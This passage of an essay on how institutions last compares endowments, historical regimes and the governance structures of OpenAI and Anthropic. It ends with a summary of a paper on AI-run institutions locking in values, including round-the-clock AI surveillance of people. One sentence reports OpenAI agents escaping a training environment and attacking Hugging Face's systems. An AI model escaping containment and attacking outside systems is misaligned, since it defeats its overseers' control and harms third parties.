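Franklin wrote detailed terms, but many modern donors give their trustees a very broad purpose. Henry Ford's son Edsel set up the Ford Foundation in 1936 for scientific, educational and charitable purposes that would serve the public welfare. He and his father left it most of the Ford Motor Company's stock, as non-voting shares. Like many waqf founders, they were protecting family wealth, because the bequests avoided an enormous inheritance tax and kept the company under the family's control.

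The foundation sold its last Ford shares in 1974. In December 1976 Henry Ford II, Edsel's son, resigned after more than 30 years as a trustee. In his resignation letter he called the foundation "a creature of capitalism" and complained that its work showed little recognition of this. No other family member joined the board until 2019.

Conservatives often cite the resignation as proof of goal drift. The foundation had moved away from the founders' political views, and the family could not reverse the change because the trustees chose their own successors. But the charter did not require the trustees to defend capitalism, and Henry Ford II had led the board when it adopted an ambitious programme of social reform in 1950. Whether the foundation drifted depends on whether its purpose was what the founders wrote or what they probably believed.

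A founder who sets narrow terms, as Buck and the Ming founder did, therefore risks making the institution too rigid. But broad terms give a court little basis for stopping trustees who pursue something the founder would have hated.

### Spending the money within a generation

Some donors avoid the choice by closing their foundations. Julius Rosenwald, who made a fortune from the retailer Sears, told his fund to spend everything within 25 years of his death. It helped build about 5,000 schools for black children in the American South and closed in 1948. John M. Olin, a conservative industrialist who had noticed what happened at Ford, wanted his foundation to close while people who shared his views still ran it, and it closed in 2005. Bill Gates plans to close the Gates Foundation by the end of 2045.

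The best argument for spending down an endowment is that the founder can choose trustees who understand its purpose, and they can finish the work before strangers replace them. Later generations will also have their own rich people to fund charity. The best argument for perpetuity is that invested money grows, and future trustees may discover better uses for it or face needs nobody can predict today.

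The hazard rate helps to show what the disagreement depends on. Suppose that the money grows at a rate r above inflation, that λ is the yearly chance that the endowment ends or abandons its purpose, and that the good each dollar does falls at a rate g as people become richer. Waiting does more good on average only if

r > λ + g

If r is 4%, g is 1.5% and λ is 1.6%, the hazard for the cash waqfs, a dollar invested for a century and then spent does about 2.5 times as much expected good as a dollar spent now. If λ is instead 3.6%, the hazard for a typical constitution, the invested dollar does only a third as much expected good as one spent now. If future trustees find much better uses for money, g could be negative, which would favour waiting. These rates are very hard to estimate in advance.

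Spending down also suits some purposes better than others. A donor can pay for a vaccine trial and then close the foundation, but a free library needs money for as long as it stays open.

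## OpenAI and Anthropic: company structures meant to protect a mission

OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading AI developers, both say they exist to make advanced AI benefit humanity. Unlike an endowment, which starts with its founder's money and so never has to please investors, they needed far more money than they started with. Building AI systems costs tens of billions of dollars, and people who invest that much usually expect profits and a say in running the company. Both companies have tried to write rules that give investors a share of the profits without letting them override the mission.

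OpenAI and Anthropic are both now public benefit corporations. Such a company can issue stock and make profits like any other, but its directors must balance stockholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of the people the company affects. A scholar of nonprofit accountability notes in The Conversation that the board itself decides how to weigh these interests and what to report about the company's benefits and harms. Delaware law governs both companies, and it allows only stockholders to sue over the balance. The form therefore allows directors to put a mission ahead of profit but does little to make them, and both companies added further protections.

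### OpenAI's first structure and the crisis of 2023

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory that intended to make its findings public and royalty-free. In 2019 it created a for-profit subsidiary to raise money, with a cap on what investors could earn. Microsoft first invested $1 billion and could receive at most 100 times that sum. By 2024 Microsoft had invested more than $13 billion, but it had no seat on the nonprofit's board. The board controlled the subsidiary and had no duty to increase its profits.

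In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying it had lost confidence in him. Time's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* reports that Microsoft, venture capitalists and OpenAI's staff, who held valuable equity, campaigned for his return. Most employees threatened to leave for Microsoft. Altman returned within five days, and two of the directors who had dismissed him resigned.

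The investors had no vote, but they didn't need one, because a board can dismiss a chief executive only if the staff will keep working for the next one. Each employee could see that the others were siding with Altman, so the board's power was not, in Weingast's terms, self-enforcing. The directors had also named no specific breach of the mission, which left employees who cared about it with nothing definite to unite around.

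### The agreement of October 2025

In late 2024 investors gave OpenAI another $6.6 billion, on the condition that the money would become debt unless OpenAI converted to a more conventional company without caps on profits. OpenAI's first plan would have ended the nonprofit's control of the business. But the attorneys general of California and Delaware can intervene when a charity's assets are at stake, and they negotiated a different arrangement. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, with 26% of the stock in a new public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group. Microsoft received 27%, and employees and other investors hold the rest.

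OpenAI also signed a memorandum with California's attorney general, which Delaware's endorsed. It has four main safeguards:

- The Foundation appoints every director of the company.
- On questions of safety and security, those directors must consider only the mission and not the company's finances.
- A safety committee of the Foundation's board can demand measures to reduce a risk, which could include halting a product's release.
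- The Foundation had one year to add a director who does not also sit on the company's board.

Aguilar and Bracy (2026) explain in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* that the Foundation's power comes from a share called Class N, which is separate from its 26% stake. This share gives the Foundation almost complete control over who sits on the company's board and sole authority over safety and security decisions. The Foundation could sell its entire 26% stake and keep both powers. The scholar in The Conversation therefore seems to confuse ownership with control in reading the 26% stake as a sign that the nonprofit gave up nearly three quarters of its control.

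The Foundation's stake gives it its own financial reason to want a high share price. Aguilar and Bracy, who belong to a coalition critical of OpenAI, think a stock market listing could value the company at $1 trillion, which would make the stake worth $260 billion. They also point out that the company's articles do not define "safety and security decisions". If directors disagree about whether a risky product launch is a safety decision or a commercial one, they can't settle it by consulting the articles.

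### OpenAI's first year under the agreement

California Attorney General Rob Bonta said in *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025) that his office had investigated for a year and a half and had won concessions to ensure that charitable assets serve their intended purpose, that safety comes first and that OpenAI stays in California. The case for OpenAI is that a nonprofit would have little influence over AI if the laboratory it controlled couldn't afford to compete. Two months after the agreement, the Japanese conglomerate SoftBank completed a $41 billion investment in OpenAI.

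Critics object most strongly to the overlap between the two boards. *OpenAI Report Card*, a hostile review of the agreement's first year, reports that nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board. A Foundation director who wanted to stop a product would usually have to overrule a board they also sit on. The Foundation met its one-year deadline about six weeks early by appointing the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano on 9 September 2026. The overlap keeps the Foundation's directors well informed about the company, but the two who don't sit on the company's board are too few to outvote the other nine.

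Some directors also have personal interests in OpenAI's business partners. The review cites court filings showing that Altman holds more than $2 billion in companies that deal with OpenAI. About two months after the agreement, OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with Cerebras, in which Altman owns shares, as do OpenAI's president and another director.

Regulators have sometimes required more. When Health Net, a nonprofit health insurer in California, became a for-profit company in 1992, they made it transfer 80% of its equity to a charitable foundation. But unlike OpenAI, Health Net did not have to raise tens of billions of dollars afterwards. If OpenAI's foundation had kept 80% of the company, there would have been little stock left to offer investors.

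OpenAI has also attracted much criticism for changing its mission statement. Its tax filings for 2022 and 2023 described AI that "safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". The filing for 2024, submitted in late 2025, gives the mission only as "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity". Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a human. The scholar in The Conversation considers the loss of "safely" a sign that profit now matters more than safety. But the new wording is close to that of the charter OpenAI published in 2018, and the company still discusses safety elsewhere, so the wording alone is weak evidence of goal drift.

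OpenAI's conduct is better evidence. It dissolved four safety teams in about two years, though at least two of them were gone before the agreement. The last closed shortly before OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a training environment and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, in an incident that became public in July 2026. California's attorney general is investigating. The safety committee, which was supposed to guard against this kind of risk, evidently did not prevent the attack, though a better-designed board might not have either. OpenAI has filed to go public and may list its shares in 2027, according to TheWrap's *Anthropic Prices Blockbuster IPO at $83 a Share, Defying AI Bubble Fears*.

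### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's seven founders had all worked at OpenAI, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote most of OpenAI's charter. They incorporated Anthropic as a public benefit corporation and added the Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023. The trust holds a special class of stock, Class T, used mainly to elect directors. Unlike OpenAI's nonprofit, the trust does not own the business.

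Morley, Berger and Simmerman, who advised Anthropic on the trust's original design, explain it in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*. The trust could first elect one of five directors, then two and eventually three, as time passed or Anthropic raised more money. The trustees also receive advance notice of certain major decisions and can request information from the company, which may refuse in some cases, for example to protect customers' secrets.

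The arrangement has five trustees and is meant to keep them financially independent of the company. Anthropic chose the first five. Since then the sitting trustees have elected new ones, much as at the Ford Foundation. They consult the company's directors and chief executive before doing so. Each trustee serves a one-year term, so the others have to reconsider each member regularly.

The current trustees include the economist Ben Bernanke, whose appointment Anthropic announced in 2026. The chair is Neil "Buddy" Shah, who made his career in global health.

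The OpenAI Foundation is a charity, so an attorney general can take it to court. Anthropic's trust has no comparable outside enforcer. Morley and colleagues say the company can enforce the trust's terms, as can groups of stockholders who have held enough stock for long enough. If the trustees neglected the mission, nobody else would clearly have the right to sue.

The 2023 design included three ways to amend the arrangement:

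- The trustees and the stockholders could agree to a change.
- The trustees and the directors could agree to one, but only until the trust gained the power to elect a majority of the board.
- A supermajority of stockholders could make a change without the trustees' consent. The required supermajority would rise over time.

Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November 2026, at a value of about $1.5 trillion, and reorganised its board for the listing. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post by a pseudonymous writer who read the company's certificate of incorporation, describes the arrangement before the listing. HeadTopics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust* describes the later one.

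| Who fills the seats | Early October 2026 | Under the November prospectus |
|---|---|---|
| The trust alone | 4 (one vacant) | 3 |
| The trust, with the consent of the board's nominating committee | – | 1 |
| Stockholders | 3 | 3 |

The prospectus describes the trust as electing a majority of the seven-seat board, but the trust can fill only three seats on its own and needs the nominating committee's consent to fill a fourth. HeadTopics expects the founders to control that committee, and a Reuters report carried by KSL confirms that Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and the chief executive's sister, will sit on it. The trust already lacked a majority in early October, when a vacancy left three directors on each side and the certificate let the chief executive break ties.

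### The founders' 50.1% vote

The founders largely control the stockholders' three seats. Anthropic's public filing of 26 October 2026 created a single Class F share, held by Founder LLC, that carries 50.1% of the votes on general stockholder matters. The final prospectus, as summarised in Libnanews' *Anthropic*, fixes this percentage for as long as the share exists, so the share's voting weight rises if Anthropic issues more stock.

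Each of the seven founders has one vote in Founder LLC, so any four can usually direct its share of the vote, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out. The founders can also vote their own stock however they like, and each founder's stock carries another 1.6% of the total vote after the listing, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. If all seven agreed, they would control about 61% of the vote.

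If no majority of founders agrees, the Class F share generally votes in the same proportions as the ordinary stockholders. This prevents a deadlock, but like John Paul II's rule for long conclaves, it can discourage compromise, since founders who expect the public stockholders to take their side have little reason to make concessions to the others.

The founders argue in the filing that they are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* reports that they have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which weakens their personal motive to put profit first. Their voting power also makes a hostile takeover almost impossible. But according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*, the filing warns that the founders' interests may differ from those of other stockholders and that no public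 company has used quite this structure before.

If fewer than three eligible founders remain for 90 days in a row, a further 450-day period starts, after which Anthropic takes the share back without paying for it. Dissolving Founder LLC can also end the arrangement.

A rough calculation shows how long this could take. Suppose that each founder has a 5% chance of leaving in any year, regardless of what the others do, so that the chance of still being there after t years is s = 0.95^t. The chance that at least three of the seven remain is

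P = Σ C(7,k) · s^k · (1−s)^(7−k) (for k from 3 to 7)

which falls to one half after about 20 years. With a 10% chance of leaving, it takes about ten years. If the share depended on a single founder with a 5% chance of leaving, it would have an even chance of lasting between 13 and 14 years. The calculation is least reliable if the founders quarrel, because several might then leave together.

Once the founders' share is gone, the board will divide into three groups of similar size, with one group elected each year for a three-year term. Ordinary stockholders can't elect a majority of the board while the trust keeps its Class T share. If that share also disappeared, someone who bought most of the stock would still need two annual elections to replace most of the seven directors. The delay would protect bad directors as much as it would protect the mission from a hostile buyer.

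### Is the trust powerless?

Anthropic's trustees elect and remove directors, and the directors run the company. The trust can't dismiss the chief executive or give him orders. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) reports that the trust can stop company decisions, but its powers in the public filings are less direct.

Critics doubt that the trustees could use even this power against the founders. Zvi Mowshowitz concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Employees receive Class E stock, which carries votes only on certain matters, and their voting power depends almost entirely on how much stock they have pledged to charity. The blogger loops found no way to override the trust in the certificate that applied in early October, and inferred that any such power must be in the trust agreement. Anthropic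 had not published that agreement, so outsiders have had to judge the trust without its most important document.

Morley and colleagues defend the stockholders' override as a failsafe against trustees who misuse their power. The worry is reasonable, because trustees who choose one another could drift from the mission as easily as a company can. The required supermajority also rises, making the override harder to use as AI becomes more powerful. But they were writing about a company whose founders were not guaranteed 50.1% of the general vote. Their defence is weaker if the people the trust is supposed to check can supply many of the votes against it.

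Anthropic's general counsel told Time that what happened at OpenAI could not happen at Anthropic. The formal reason, a spokesperson said in TheWrap's *After OpenAI’s Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*, is that the trust cannot remove employees. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who spoke with Anthropic while it was designing the trust, thought it could happen. She is right in principle, because directors appointed by the trust could join other directors to replace the chief executive.

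So it goes too far to call the trust powerless. Three directors who don't owe their seats to the founders can ask questions and object, and with one more vote they can block a decision. But the trust is weakest when the founders and staff unite against it. OpenAI's board lost that kind of fight in 2023 even though no clause allowed anyone to overrule it, so removing Anthropic's override might not help the trustees much.

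### How the two designs handle the five failures

Most of these safeguards are too new for anyone to know whether they work.

| Failure | What events have tested | What exists only on paper |
|---|---|---|
| Rigidity | Both companies changed their structures when they needed capital | Anthropic's rising threshold for overriding the trust |
| Goal drift | OpenAI gave up its profit caps; Anthropic dropped a promise to pause | OpenAI's rule that directors ignore finances on safety questions |
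| Usurpation | OpenAI's board dismissed Altman and had to take him back | The Foundation's special share, or the trust's votes, used against the management |
| Succession crisis | OpenAI had two interim chief executives in five days | The end of Anthropic's founder share |
| Incompetence | OpenAI's safeguards failed to prevent the Hugging Face attack | Yearly reappointment of Anthropic's trustees |

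Neither company has suffered much from rigidity. OpenAI changed its structure in 2019 and 2025, each time to attract investors. Anthropic's change in 2026 gave investors less power than usual but gave the founders more. Founders who write their company's rules can loosen the limits on themselves, as some presidents have by amending constitutions.

Anthropic also faces a serious accusation of goal drift. In February 2026 it dropped a commitment to pause development unilaterally if its safety measures were inadequate. The day before the listing, the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a statement accusing the company of abandoning its promises. Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?* names the Nobel laureates Oliver Hart and Sheldon Glashow among the signatories.

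Amodei had answered similar criticism in October with a list of costly decisions, which Mowshowitz relays in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Anthropic had delayed a powerful model called Mythos, blocked many biology-related requests, refused to sell to companies based in China and clashed with the US defence department. Mowshowitz accepts that these decisions cost the company a good deal. They are evidence that the mission still affects what Anthropic does, but they don't replace the promise to pause, which would have mattered most when stopping was very expensive. Anthropic's legal purpose, to "responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity", is also broad enough to fit both the promise and its removal.

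The two companies guard differently against incompetent overseers. OpenAI's Foundation now has a director who specialises in AI safety, but the two directors it added in July 2026 came from banking and finance. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's trust looks like a body for good governance rather than for AI safety. The same could be said of the Anthropic board's safety and risk committee, whose members are the head of the drug company Novartis and a former White House official. Such people may be good at spotting mismanagement, but they probably depend on the company's own researchers to tell them whether a model is dangerous.

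Anthropic's hardest succession will come when its founders leave. The trust is then supposed to become the main guardian of the mission. But if the founders stay for 20 years, the trustees at that point may never have exercised power without them. Those trustees will also have been chosen by earlier trustees, whom the founders could overrule whenever enough employees agreed.

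## What the cases share and what a durable design requires

Founders usually guard best against the failure they have just seen. The Venetians had lived under hereditary doges, the first Ming emperor knew how ministers had taken over earlier dynasties, and popes changed the election rules after elections that had gone badly. Many of their devices worked, but trouble then came from threats they had watched less closely. The table shows each case's main device against each failure, how it turned out, and the devices' drawbacks.

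| Case | Rigidity | Goal drift | Usurpation | Succession crisis | Incompetence | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Venice | Oath revised at each vacancy: worked | No device: council became hereditary | Limits on the doge, Council of Ten: worked, with some luck | Lots and votes: worked | Votes screened candidates: unclear | A closed ruling class |
| Royal houses and family firms | No device | No device | An heir young enough to wait: mostly worked | Eldest son inherits: worked if there was a son | Adopted heirs in Japanese firms: probably worked | Children and fools on thrones |
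| Catholic Church | Popes can change election rules: worked | Doctrine may develop but not reverse: disputed | Celibacy, two-thirds rule: mostly worked | Conclave: worked, except in 1378 | No way to replace an incapable pope | Deadlocks, and no judge over the pope |
| Imperial China | Adjustable examinations: worked until the 1800s | Death for proposing changes: evaded | No chancellor: stopped ministers, but not a prince or eunuchs | Founder's text: failed in 1402, helped in 1521 | Examinations: worked for officials, not emperors | Hidden evasion, growing stipends |
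| Constitutions | Amendment: worked where it was easy | Unamendable clauses, courts: mixed | Term limits: often failed | Fixed terms: worked in Mexico | No clear evidence | Easy amendment also helps presidents stay |
| Endowments | Cy-près: worked | Narrow terms: mostly worked | Sacred status: protected waqfs until the 1800s | Managers or courts name successors: mostly worked | Courts can replace managers: partly worked | Money tied to outdated uses |
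| AI companies | Restructuring: worked | Mission clauses: doubtful | Board could dismiss the chief executive: failed in 2023 | Trustees elect trustees: untested | Safety committee: failed to prevent an attack | At Anthropic, more power for the founders |

Historians study several of these cases because they lasted, so survivorship bias rules out reading the table as success rates. Among these cases, institutions handled succession best. Birth order, a mixture of lots and votes, and a two-thirds majority are very different procedures, but each usually produced one winner whom the losers could recognise. The institutions were worst at preventing goal drift. Only narrowly written endowments kept closely to their purpose, and their narrow terms made them rigid.

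### How solving one failure worsens another

A body strong enough to stop a usurper can also protect whoever controls it, as Venice's Council of Ten did. Shutting people out of power gives them a reason to seize it, as the closing of the Great Council probably did.

It is hard to settle a succession quickly and also choose a competent ruler, because a quick settlement needs a fact that nobody can dispute. People can agree on who was born first but rarely on who is most capable. The Ottomans at first let princes fight for the throne, which led to civil wars, and later chose sultans by seniority, which put untrained men in power. This trade-off is probably the easiest to soften, by training an heir long before the vacancy or by giving a weak ruler a capable minister.

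Rules meant to prevent drift tend to make institutions rigid at first, and people later find ways around the rules they can't change. Ming grand secretaries did a chancellor's work, waqf managers let leases lapse for a few days before renewing them, and theologians multiplied the exceptions to the ban on usury. These workarounds kept the institutions running, but nobody had openly agreed to them, and in China they also gave eunuchs power that no rule limited. Amending rules openly makes changes visible, but presidents have also used amendments to escape term limits.

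A hypothetical example shows how much such side effects matter. Suppose an institution has a 1% chance of ending each year: 0.3% from succession crises, 0.3% from usurpation, and 0.1% each from rigidity, drift, incompetence and outside causes. Its median lifespan is 69 years. A rule that eliminated succession crises would raise that to 99 years. But if the rule also put less competent people in office, raising the annual risk from incompetence to 0.3%, the median would be only 77 years. If that risk rose to 0.4%, the median would be back at 69.

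Removing a failure that makes up a share s of the total hazard multiplies the median life by

1 / (1 − s)

so an institution can last ten times as long only if its founders remove 90% of the total. The Benedictine abbeys are a real example. Internal failures made up about a third of their hazard of 0.18% a year. Without any internal failures, their median life would have risen from about 385 years to about 570, because rulers would still have closed them.

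The dangers are often linked, which this arithmetic leaves out. The empires of Alexander the Great, Genghis Khan and Charlemagne all broke up in succession conflicts, according to OUPblog, and the threat of such conflicts made it hard for European states to invest in administration and other long-term projects. A good succession rule may therefore also reduce the danger from incompetence or conquest.

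### Ostrom's villages

Great states are too few and too different for us to separate these effects by comparing them. Villages that share a pasture, a forest or an irrigation system are far more common, and some have governed themselves for centuries. In *Governing the Commons*, Ostrom (1990) compared long-lived examples in Switzerland, Japan, Spain and the Philippines. Their rules differed widely, so she looked for underlying principles and found eight.

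Törbel, a Swiss mountain village of about 600 people, set up an association in 1483 to regulate its summer pasture, forests and waste land. A rule from 1517 forbids any citizen to send more cows to the pasture than he can feed through the winter. An official fines offenders and keeps half of each fine. Cheating is hard to hide because someone has to count the cows anyway to work out each family's share of the summer's cheese. For timber, a forester marks the trees, work teams cut them into roughly equal stacks, and a lottery assigns the stacks to households.

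Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás (2010), in *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management*, tested the principles on 91 later studies, from which they drew 77 cases, including many failures. A case supports a principle if the community followed the principle and succeeded, or did not follow it and failed. They also split three of the principles in two.

| Principle | Törbel's version | Supporting cases per opposing case |
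|---|---|---|
| Clear limits on who may use the resource | Buying land gives an outsider no right to the pasture | 5.3 |
| Clear limits of the resource itself | Boundaries listed in a 1507 inventory | 2.2 |
| Rules that fit local conditions | Herds limited by winter fodder | 5.0 |
| Benefits in proportion to contributions | Maintenance work usually depends on the number of cows | 10.0 |
| Users help to change the rules | All citizens vote on the statutes | 2.8 |
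| Monitoring | The cow count | 3.8 |
| Monitors who are users or answer to them | Cattle owners elect the officials | 11.7 |
| Penalties that rise with the offence | Fines, though Japan has clearer examples | 2.3 |
| Quick, cheap ways to settle disputes | Lots for timber prevent some disputes | 3.2 |
| The state accepts the users' right to organise | The village makes its own statutes | 2.2 |
| Layers of organisation in larger systems | User groups sit within village, canton and federation | 2.0 |

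Success was linked much more closely to having monitors who answered to the users, the strongest result, than to having layers of organisation, the weakest. Of the 28 communities whose monitors answered to the users, 27 succeeded, compared with two of the ten whose monitors did not. Of the 40 with layers of organisation, 27 succeeded, compared with four of the 11 without.

Ostrom picked her communities because they had endured, so the review is a better test than her book because it includes failures. But success in the review means good long-term management of a resource, which may be much shorter than centuries. Cox and colleagues also relied on what each study reported, and most studies covered only some of the principles. The condition of a resource can also affect how people manage it. Among 95 Indian forests, those with guards were in worse condition, apparently because villagers hired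 guards once a forest was already in trouble.

Mild penalties can help when rules are rigid. In three Japanese villages that Ostrom describes, penalties ranged from some cash or sake for the guard to banishment. In one village, Hirano, a guard once caught thirty people, including the heads of leading households, cutting poles on the common land before the official opening day because they thought the headman had set the date too late to save their vegetables. Their penalty was a donation to the village school, and the rule survived even though it made little sense on that occasion. Swiss villages that require unanimity to change their rules, by contrast, have been slower to adapt to the rising cost of labour.

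How far the principles apply to states is uncertain. These villagers knew one another, had fairly similar wealth and expected their children to farm the same land, so they valued a good reputation highly. They also faced a version of Venice's trade-off. The rules that protected Törbel's pasture also kept newcomers out unless existing members admitted them, although women from outside could marry in, according to Swissinfo.

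### Why people keep an arrangement they dislike

Ostrom's principles help people keep rules that suit most of them, but they do not explain why an arrangement can last when everyone would prefer a different one. The economists Daron Acemoglu, Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin (2012) explain this in *Dynamics and Stability of Constitutions, Coalitions, and Clubs*. They prove that, if people care enough about the future, an arrangement is stable when no coalition able to change it prefers another stable arrangement.

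One example is an elite that rules through an absolute monarchy. It could grant a constitution that shares power with the middle class. The middle class would then feel safe enough to invest, tax revenue would rise, and both groups would be better off. But the middle class could then decide what comes next, and it would choose full democracy, which the elite likes least.

Democracy is stable because the middle class controls it and wants nothing else. The constitution is unstable because the middle class can replace it with democracy. The elite therefore has to choose between absolute rule and democracy. It keeps absolute rule, even though both groups would prefer the constitution to it.

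Suppose the elite gets 5 a year under absolute rule, 7 under the constitution and 2 under democracy, and that democracy would follow after one year. If δ is again the weight on next year, the elite gains from the reform only if

7(1 − δ) + 2δ > 5

which means that δ must be below 0.4. An elite that cares more about the future than this will refuse. In Weingast's game, patience helped citizens defend their rights, but here it blocks an improvement.

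A clause requiring the elite's consent to any further change would prevent the middle class from introducing democracy alone. The constitution would then be stable, so the elite would grant it. Entrenchment can therefore make a reform possible, though in this example it would also give the elite a permanent veto.

Designers can use the theory to test each rule by asking who could change it and where the changes would end. El Salvador's term limit failed this test once one party controlled both the legislature and the constitutional court. The theory's main weakness is that it assumes people foresee the whole chain of later changes. The cardinals who elected Urban VI did not foresee electing a rival to him within six months.

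### Large organisations and rule by the few

Törbel was small enough for all its citizens to vote on its rules. *Oligarchy*, a set of extracts from the sociologist Robert Michels's 1911 book on socialist parties and trade unions, argues that no large organisation can stay democratic. Thousands of members cannot meet and decide everything together, so they elect delegates. As the work becomes more specialised, the delegates acquire skills and information that the members lack. Soon the members can't easily replace these delegates, who begin to defend their own positions.

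Michels describes how early unions tried to prevent this. Leagues of Italian farm workers elected their chief by a four-fifths majority, and he needed every member's signature before he could negotiate over wages. Some English unions chose delegates by lot or in rotation, but stopped when the job began to require public speaking and expert knowledge. Venice could keep using lots because they chose only electors, and the doge had to win a vote.

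Training widened the gap. Of the 141 students at the German socialists' party school in 1910–11, 101 already worked for the labour movement or found jobs in it as soon as the course ended, and the other 40 went back to manual labour. Michels thought laws against leaders' power tend to weaken before the leaders do, but he placed some hope in educated members who keep questioning authority.

*Laboratories of Oligarchy* (Shaw and Hill, 2014) tests the idea on 683 wikis, websites that volunteers write together, and reports that it held as the wikis grew large and complex. Others doubt that it is the "iron law" Michels claimed. The management scholar Thomas Diefenbach tries to refute the law and argues that democratic organisations can avoid oligarchy, according to a summary of his article by the reading group TSElosophers (2020). *Plebeian cooperativism* (Christiaens) argues that critics of worker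 cooperatives misread both Michels and current research. Michels's claim is easier to defend as a strong tendency than as a law without exceptions.

Oligarchy does not always threaten stability. Venice lasted for centuries under a narrow nobility. But oligarchy does defeat the purpose of a union that exists to give its members a voice. Building a large organisation out of small self-governing groups might prevent oligarchy, but such layering has the weakest support of the principles in Cox's review.

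### Handing over power and skill

Michels's leaders are hard to replace because they know things that others don't. Samo Burja, who writes about how institutions rise and decay, makes this difficulty central to *The succession problem*. He argues that a successor must receive both the power of the office and the skill to use it. Successors who have only the power misuse the institution, while those who have only the skill can't make others follow.

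City Journal explains that skill is difficult to pass on because much of what keeps an organisation working is missing from its official chart. This includes private networks, unwritten plans, and jobs with more or less power than their titles suggest. The magazine recommends writing down crucial knowledge and training people in real posts, as the Roman Republic did when it moved young members of the elite through military and civil offices.

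The distinction fits some of the historical cases. The confined Ottoman princes inherited power without the skill to use it. Zhang Juzheng, in Ming China, was skilled, but his power was not secure.

But preparing an heir brings back the crown-prince problem, as *Last step to the throne* points out. The danger is smaller if several people train for the post and electors choose among them later.

Burja's model has little systematic evidence behind it. Readers complained that his essay examines no real handovers and that the model suits founders better than groups with shared leadership, such as church congregations whose members control their leaders. The papacy does not fit the model well either, because a pope gets his power from the cardinals after his predecessor is gone.

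### Incentives, norms and organisation

Bellanca (2026), in *Institutional Failure Modes*, proposes a more general theory. It holds that a durable institution needs people who gain from it, shared beliefs that it is right, and an organisation that carries out its rules and trains newcomers. Bellanca argues that each of these depends on the other two and that a different failure follows when one is missing:

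- Without shared beliefs, the institution works until a crisis makes people question its authority. Bellanca's example is independent central banks after 2008.
- Without incentives, it keeps its good name but gradually loses money and staff.
- Without organisation, people support it, but each generation carries out its rules differently.

European welfare states are Bellanca's example of all three together. Pensioners and patients had benefits to defend, people came to see social protection as a right, and large agencies delivered it.

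The theory is a useful checklist, but Bellanca says that these examples are illustrations and do not identify causes. One of them does not fit the theory's categories. Bellanca classes the administrative reforms of post-communist Europe as lacking organisation, but describes them as having some organisation and weak incentives. The Ming ban on chancellors also fits the theory poorly. It had the founder's moral authority and a bureaucracy behind it, but emperors had little incentive to do all the work themselves. The theory predicts that such a rule would run short of resources, but officials worked around it instead.

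### Requirements for a durable design

The grades below depend on the kind of evidence for each requirement. A well-supported requirement rests on comparisons between successes and failures or on simple arithmetic. A plausible one fits several cases, and a conjectural one rests mostly on argument.

- Defences against every large danger (well supported). This follows from the arithmetic of hazards.
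- A succession rule that quickly produces one winner whom rivals can recognise (well supported). When European states changed their rules, monarchs were much safer under primogeniture than under election or seniority.
- Monitors who answer to the people the rules benefit (well supported in small communities, plausible in large ones). Visitations by monks from other abbeys are a larger-scale example.
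- Rules that powerful people gain more from keeping than from breaking (plausible). The long safety of the waqfs and the defeat of OpenAI's board in 2023 both fit this.
- A way to change rules that the people in office do not control (plausible). The doge's oath is the clearest example. Flexible constitutions also last longer, though partly by definition.
- Successors who receive both training and real authority (plausible). The best evidence comes from Japanese firms, where the cause of the advantage is in dispute.
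- Many self-governing units instead of one (plausible). The Benedictine abbeys are the main example.
- Incentives, norms and organisation that support one another (conjectural). Nobody has tested whether an institution needs all three.
- An outside judge of whether the institution still serves its purpose (conjectural). Courts do this for charities, but a court can drift too.

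## The proposal to let AI systems run a permanent institution

Every institution described so far depends on people, who die, disagree about their instructions and have interests of their own. In a 2023 paper from Forethought, a research group that studies how advanced AI could affect the long-run future, Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that AGI could remove that dependence. *AGI and Lock-in* concludes that an institution staffed by AI systems could pursue a fixed purpose for millions of years.

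### The three claims and what they assume

The argument has three claims, all about what would be possible once AGI exists:

- People could preserve a detailed record of almost any set of values far into the future without losing any of it.
- With enough investment, they could build an AI-run institution that would very probably pursue those values competently until something outside stopped it, or until the values themselves required it to stop.
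- If most of the world's economic and military powers set up such an institution and gave it the means to defend itself, it could continue for at least millions of years and perhaps for trillions.

Founding such an institution would be a lock-in, an event that largely settles some important feature of the long-run future. Finnveden and colleagues say little about how likely anyone is to found one.

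For an institution to have a 90% chance of lasting a million years, its yearly chance of failing must be about one in ten million. The yearly chance for Benedictine abbeys was about 17,000 times higher.

The argument assumes that developers have solved alignment, meaning that they can build AI systems that pursue the intended goals. It also assumes an institution that no rival can match in wealth or military power. To stay dominant, the institution would have to prevent others from building weapons of mass destruction, creating a rival power, or settling space on their own.

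In the extreme case, an AI system would watch each person around the clock. Renting chips that probably matched the computing power of a human brain cost about $10 an hour in 2022, or $88,000 a year for each person, several times the average world income. If the price fell sixfold every decade, the slowest historical rate that Finnveden and colleagues cite, the annual cost per person would be about $2,400 after 20 years. They think much less surveillance would probably be enough.

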